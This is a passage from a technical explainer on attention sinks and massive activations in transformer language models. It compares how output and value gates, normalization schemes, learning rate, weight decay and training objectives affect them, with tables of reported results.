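Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ gⱼ vⱼ = Zᵢ Σⱼ Ãᵢⱼ vⱼ, with Zᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ gⱼ and Ãᵢⱼ = Aᵢⱼ gⱼ / Zᵢ

The new shares Ãᵢⱼ again add up to 1, and Zᵢ scales the whole output. Because gⱼ is the same for every later query, the head can make Zᵢ small for one query and large for another only by attending mostly to tokens with closed gates for the first and open gates for the second. Suppose the first token has a gate of 0.01 and all other gates are fully open. A head that gives the first token 90% of its attention then has Zᵢ = 0.109, so it outputs almost nothing, but only because it uses the first token as a sink.

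This would explain why the value gate cut the largest activation from 1,053 to 125 while the first token still received 29.7% of the attention. The gate can shorten the sink's value vector directly, so the model needs a massive activation less for that purpose, but the head still needs the sink. Qiu and colleagues' own figures show that the value gate reduces attention to the first token by more than a third, although they write that it doesn't. An output gate reduces it far more.

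### Other effects of gates

Gates also improve predictions, and not just because they add parameters. In the 15-billion-parameter models, a gate for every coordinate adds 201 million parameters and lowers perplexity from 6.026 to 5.761. Adding the same number of parameters as extra query heads lowers it only to 5.953. A single gate per head adds just 1.6 million parameters and lowers it to 5.792. Qiu and colleagues report that gates add less than 2% to the running time. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found a much smaller benefit in their models, where perplexity fell from 10.1 to 10.0 at best.

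Some of the improvement may be unrelated to sinks. Wang argues that value gates also filter noise, because they can suppress a vector whose content is mostly irrelevant. To separate the two effects, Wang added value gates to models that already had a learned b. This lowered the loss by at most 0.0036 at 10 million parameters, but by 0.0084 to 0.0089 at 350 million, close to the 0.0103 from b itself. Wang concludes that filtering matters as much as the ability to output nothing at 350 million parameters. That comparison is weak because the figure for b has a large standard error, but there is better evidence that filtering helps more at the larger size.

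Gated models are also easier to train at high learning rates. A 48-layer model with 1.7 billion parameters diverged at a learning rate of 0.008 without a gate but trained successfully with one. Qiu and colleagues suggest that smaller activations cause fewer rounding errors in the 16-bit numbers used for training.

Gating's effect on long texts depends on whether they exceed the length the model was trained on. Qiu and colleagues trained their gated and ungated models to handle 32,000 tokens. At that length, the gated model scored 79.8 and the ungated one 79.5 on RULER, a test of long-context abilities. After they stretched the position encoding to cover 128,000 tokens without further training, the gated model scored 58.8 at that length and the ungated one 31.7. They suspect that the ungated model's sinks don't adapt well to the changed rotation of queries and keys. The nearly equal scores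 at 32,000 tokens are evidence that sinks do little harm within the trained length.

### Gates that stay open

In 2026, Rizwan and colleagues compared four small models, each with about 1 million parameters, and got a result that seems to contradict Qiu and colleagues. Like Qiu and colleagues' gate, theirs was applied to the attention output and computed from the current token, but it didn't clearly reduce the sink. Their results are averages over three training runs.

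| Model | Attention to first token | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax attention | 31.6% | 74.9 |
| Softmax attention with output gate | 26.1% | 36.2 |
| Hybrid (three linear layers per gated softmax layer) | 18.3% | 97.9 |
| Hybrid with attention residuals | 20.2% | 38.9 |

The gate halved the largest activation, but the change in the first token's share of attention is well within the variation between runs. In the three runs of the plain softmax model, that share was 45.5%, 8.9% and 40.5%.

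The gate's values, not its position, can explain this result. Rizwan and colleagues trained for only 1,500 steps, and their gate stayed mostly open, with a mean value of 0.686, compared with 0.116 for Qiu and colleagues' most effective gate. Qiu and colleagues had deliberately built a mostly open gate, the one that never goes below 0.5. Its mean value was 0.653, and the first token still received 45.1% of the attention. An output gate therefore removes sinks only if it learns to close during training.

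Attention residuals replace the running sum of the residual stream. Each layer's input is a weighted average of earlier blocks' outputs bₙ,

h = Σₙ αₙ bₙ

where the weights αₙ come from a softmax and add up to 1. This lowered the largest activation by 60% but didn't lower attention to the first token. Part of the reduction is built in, since an average can't exceed the largest value that goes into it, whereas a sum can.

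The evidence that attention sinks and massive activations can occur separately is weaker in these small models than in the 15-billion-parameter model with a value gate. None of the small models' average peaks reaches 100, the usual minimum for a massive activation. The hybrid models also failed to learn to retrieve a value from the text, scoring below chance.

### Changing the normalization

Massive activations can accumulate because pre-norm models don't limit what a block adds to the residual stream. Sandwich normalization adds a second RMSNorm after the block:

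hᵢ₊₁ = hᵢ + RMSNorm(Fᵢ(RMSNorm(hᵢ)))

Ignoring the learned gain, no block in a model with 4,096 dimensions can now add more than 64 to any coordinate. A coordinate could reach the thousands only if dozens of blocks changed it in the same direction.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested this design and two others. One keeps the RMSNorm on the block's output but normalizes only queries and keys on the input side (QKNorm). The other, DynamicTanh, replaces RMSNorm with a function that treats each coordinate separately. Apart from a learned gain and shift, it computes

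x = tanh(αh)

where α is a learned number and tanh keeps every result between −1 and 1.

| Normalization | Sink ratio | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm (standard) | 46.0% | 3,818 | 10.1 |
| Sandwich | 44.7% | 520 | 9.8 |
| Sandwich with QKNorm | 42.0% | 92 | 10.0 |
| DynamicTanh | 61.0% | 153 | 10.0 |

All three designs reduce the largest activation by at least 86% and slightly improve perplexity, but none comes close to removing the sinks. With DynamicTanh, the largest activation is 153, which is still above 100. Sun, Canziani and colleagues conclude that DynamicTanh prevents massive activations entirely, but whether 153 counts as massive depends on the median, which they don't report.

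DynamicTanh removes the benefit of a massive activation. Under RMSNorm, one value of 2,622 shrinks all the other coordinates of the same token almost to zero. Under tanh, that value becomes 1 and the others are unaffected, so with α = 0.5, an ordinary 0.2 becomes 0.1 whether or not the token has a massive activation. The model can't use a huge value to make a token's vector constant, yet it has the highest sink ratio of the four. Its sinks are still on the first token, and it isn't known how the model creates them.

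The QKNorm result is harder to interpret. Sun, Canziani and colleagues take the drop to 92 as confirmation that massive activations mainly serve to influence queries and keys. But this design also computes the value vectors from unnormalized hidden states, so a massive activation would greatly disturb them. That alone could make the model less likely to learn to produce one.

Gu and colleagues tested the older post-norm design, which normalizes the residual stream itself. Sinks still formed, with a sink ratio of 13.5% compared with 18.2% for pre-norm. Massive values still appeared just before each normalization, but not in the hidden states passed to the next block. Sinks also formed with six position-encoding schemes, including no encoding at all, at ratios between 18.2% and 35.5%.

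### Learning rate, weight decay and training length

In Gu and colleagues' standard run of 20,000 steps, sinks appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000, after about 1 to 2 billion tokens, and then became more common. A lower learning rate delayed them and left fewer at the end, even when the model trained for more steps to compensate. Batch size made no difference.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues varied the settings of their 7-billion-parameter model one at a time. The standard run uses 100 billion tokens and a peak learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴, which falls to a tenth of that by the end.

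| Change | Sink ratio | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.0% | 3,818 | 10.1 |
| Learning rate 7.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 18.6% | 1,447 | 11.8 |
| Learning rate 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 31.8% | 2,251 | 10.7 |
| Learning rate 6 × 10⁻⁴ | 51.5% | 3,773 | 10.0 |
| Learning rate 1.2 × 10⁻³ | 39.2% | 2,723 | 10.2 |
| Learning rate doesn't fall | 56.8% | 2,870 | 10.7 |
| Optimizer setting β₂ = 0.999 instead of 0.95 | 20.9% | 1,855 | 10.7 |
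| 200 billion tokens | 63.3% | 1,848 | 9.5 |

(β₂ controls how slowly the optimizer updates its estimate of typical gradient sizes.)

The sink ratio is mostly higher in models that predict text better, and Sun, Canziani and colleagues treat a high ratio as a sign of healthy training. An exception is the run with a constant learning rate, which they list among the favourable settings. It has the second-highest sink ratio in the table but a clearly worse perplexity.

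Training changes can move attention sinks and massive activations in opposite directions. Doubling the training tokens raised the sink ratio by 17 percentage points but halved the largest activation. Turning off weight decay lowered the sink ratio but increased the largest activation.

Weight decay encourages sinks only up to a point. In Gu and colleagues' models, raising it from 0 to 0.5 increased the sink ratio from 15.2% to 41.1%, with a slightly worse loss. At 2.0 the ratio was only 6.1% and the loss much worse, and at 5.0 the sinks were gone. A model can therefore lack sinks because it trained badly, so the absence of sinks is not in itself an improvement.

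The amount of distinct training text affects whether sinks form, separately from the number of training steps. Gu and colleagues kept the steps fixed but reduced the data from 5 billion tokens to as few as 50 million, repeating it more often. With too little data, sinks disappeared. The smaller datasets also led to overfitting, but further tests suggested that this wasn't why the sinks disappeared.

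### Changing what the model has to predict

Rizwan and colleagues removed most of the sink without changing the architecture. They normally trained their small softmax model to predict both every token and the answer to a question at the end of the text. When they trained it only on the answer, the first token's share of attention fell from 31.6% to 4.9%, and the largest activation fell from 74.9 to 26.2. The model answered about a third of the questions correctly in both cases. The first token's share was between 4.6% and 5.1% in all three answer-only runs, so this drop is much more reliable than the difference between their architectures.

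The result fits the idea that heads use sinks at positions where they have nothing useful to read, since most such positions no longer affected the loss. It also resembles the context-length ablation, in which leaving out predictions from short contexts removed most sinks. The method has little practical value as a remedy, because a language model has to learn to predict every token.

Other changes to the training text at most move the sink. When Gu and colleagues replaced the first token of every training text with a random one, the sink stayed on the first token, with a ratio of 27.0%. When they randomized the first two tokens, the sink moved to the second, with a ratio of 14.1%, compared with 2.0% for the first. Restricting each token's attention to a small enough window did prevent sinks, but it also keeps tokens from attending far back within a layer.

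### Which current models have these changes

Su and colleagues distinguish designs that replace the sink with an explicit mechanism, such as a gate or learned bias, from designs that try to remove its cause, for example by changing the softmax. They and others describe recent open-weight models, most of which use an explicit mechanism.

| Model | Relevant design | What is known about its sinks |
|---|---|---|
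| Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B | Standard softmax, no gate | Can form on newlines and full stops |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Standard softmax, no gate | Only on BOS in the prose tested |
| Qwen3 8B | Standard softmax, no gate | On the first token, with secondary sinks in later layers |
| GPT-OSS | Learned b in each head | Still present on the first token |
| Qwen3-Next | Learned gate on the attention output | Similar gates removed most sinks in experiments |
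| Kimi K3 | Gated attention in 24 layers, linear attention in 69 | No sink measurements in its technical report |

Rizwan and colleagues describe Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model. They point out that its developers report benchmark scores for contexts of up to a million tokens but not how much attention the first token receives. The linear layers don't produce attention shares, so a sink ratio for this model could cover only the other 24 layers.

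New designs don't change models already trained, so the earlier cautions about newlines still apply in full to Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, which remain common in research on model internals. In Qwen3, the main concern is newlines that become secondary sinks in the middle layers.

A newline is less likely to become a strong sink in a model with an effective output gate. The best evidence is the 4.5% sink ratio from Sun, Canziani and colleagues, because they count sinks on any token in the first half of the text. Qiu and colleagues' 4.8% covers only the first token, so it would miss a sink on a later newline. Neither study tested newlines separately, and a gate may close less reliably in some models than in others.

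In a model with sandwich normalization or a gate on its values, a newline could attract a large share of attention without a massive activation, so the norm check described earlier would miss it.
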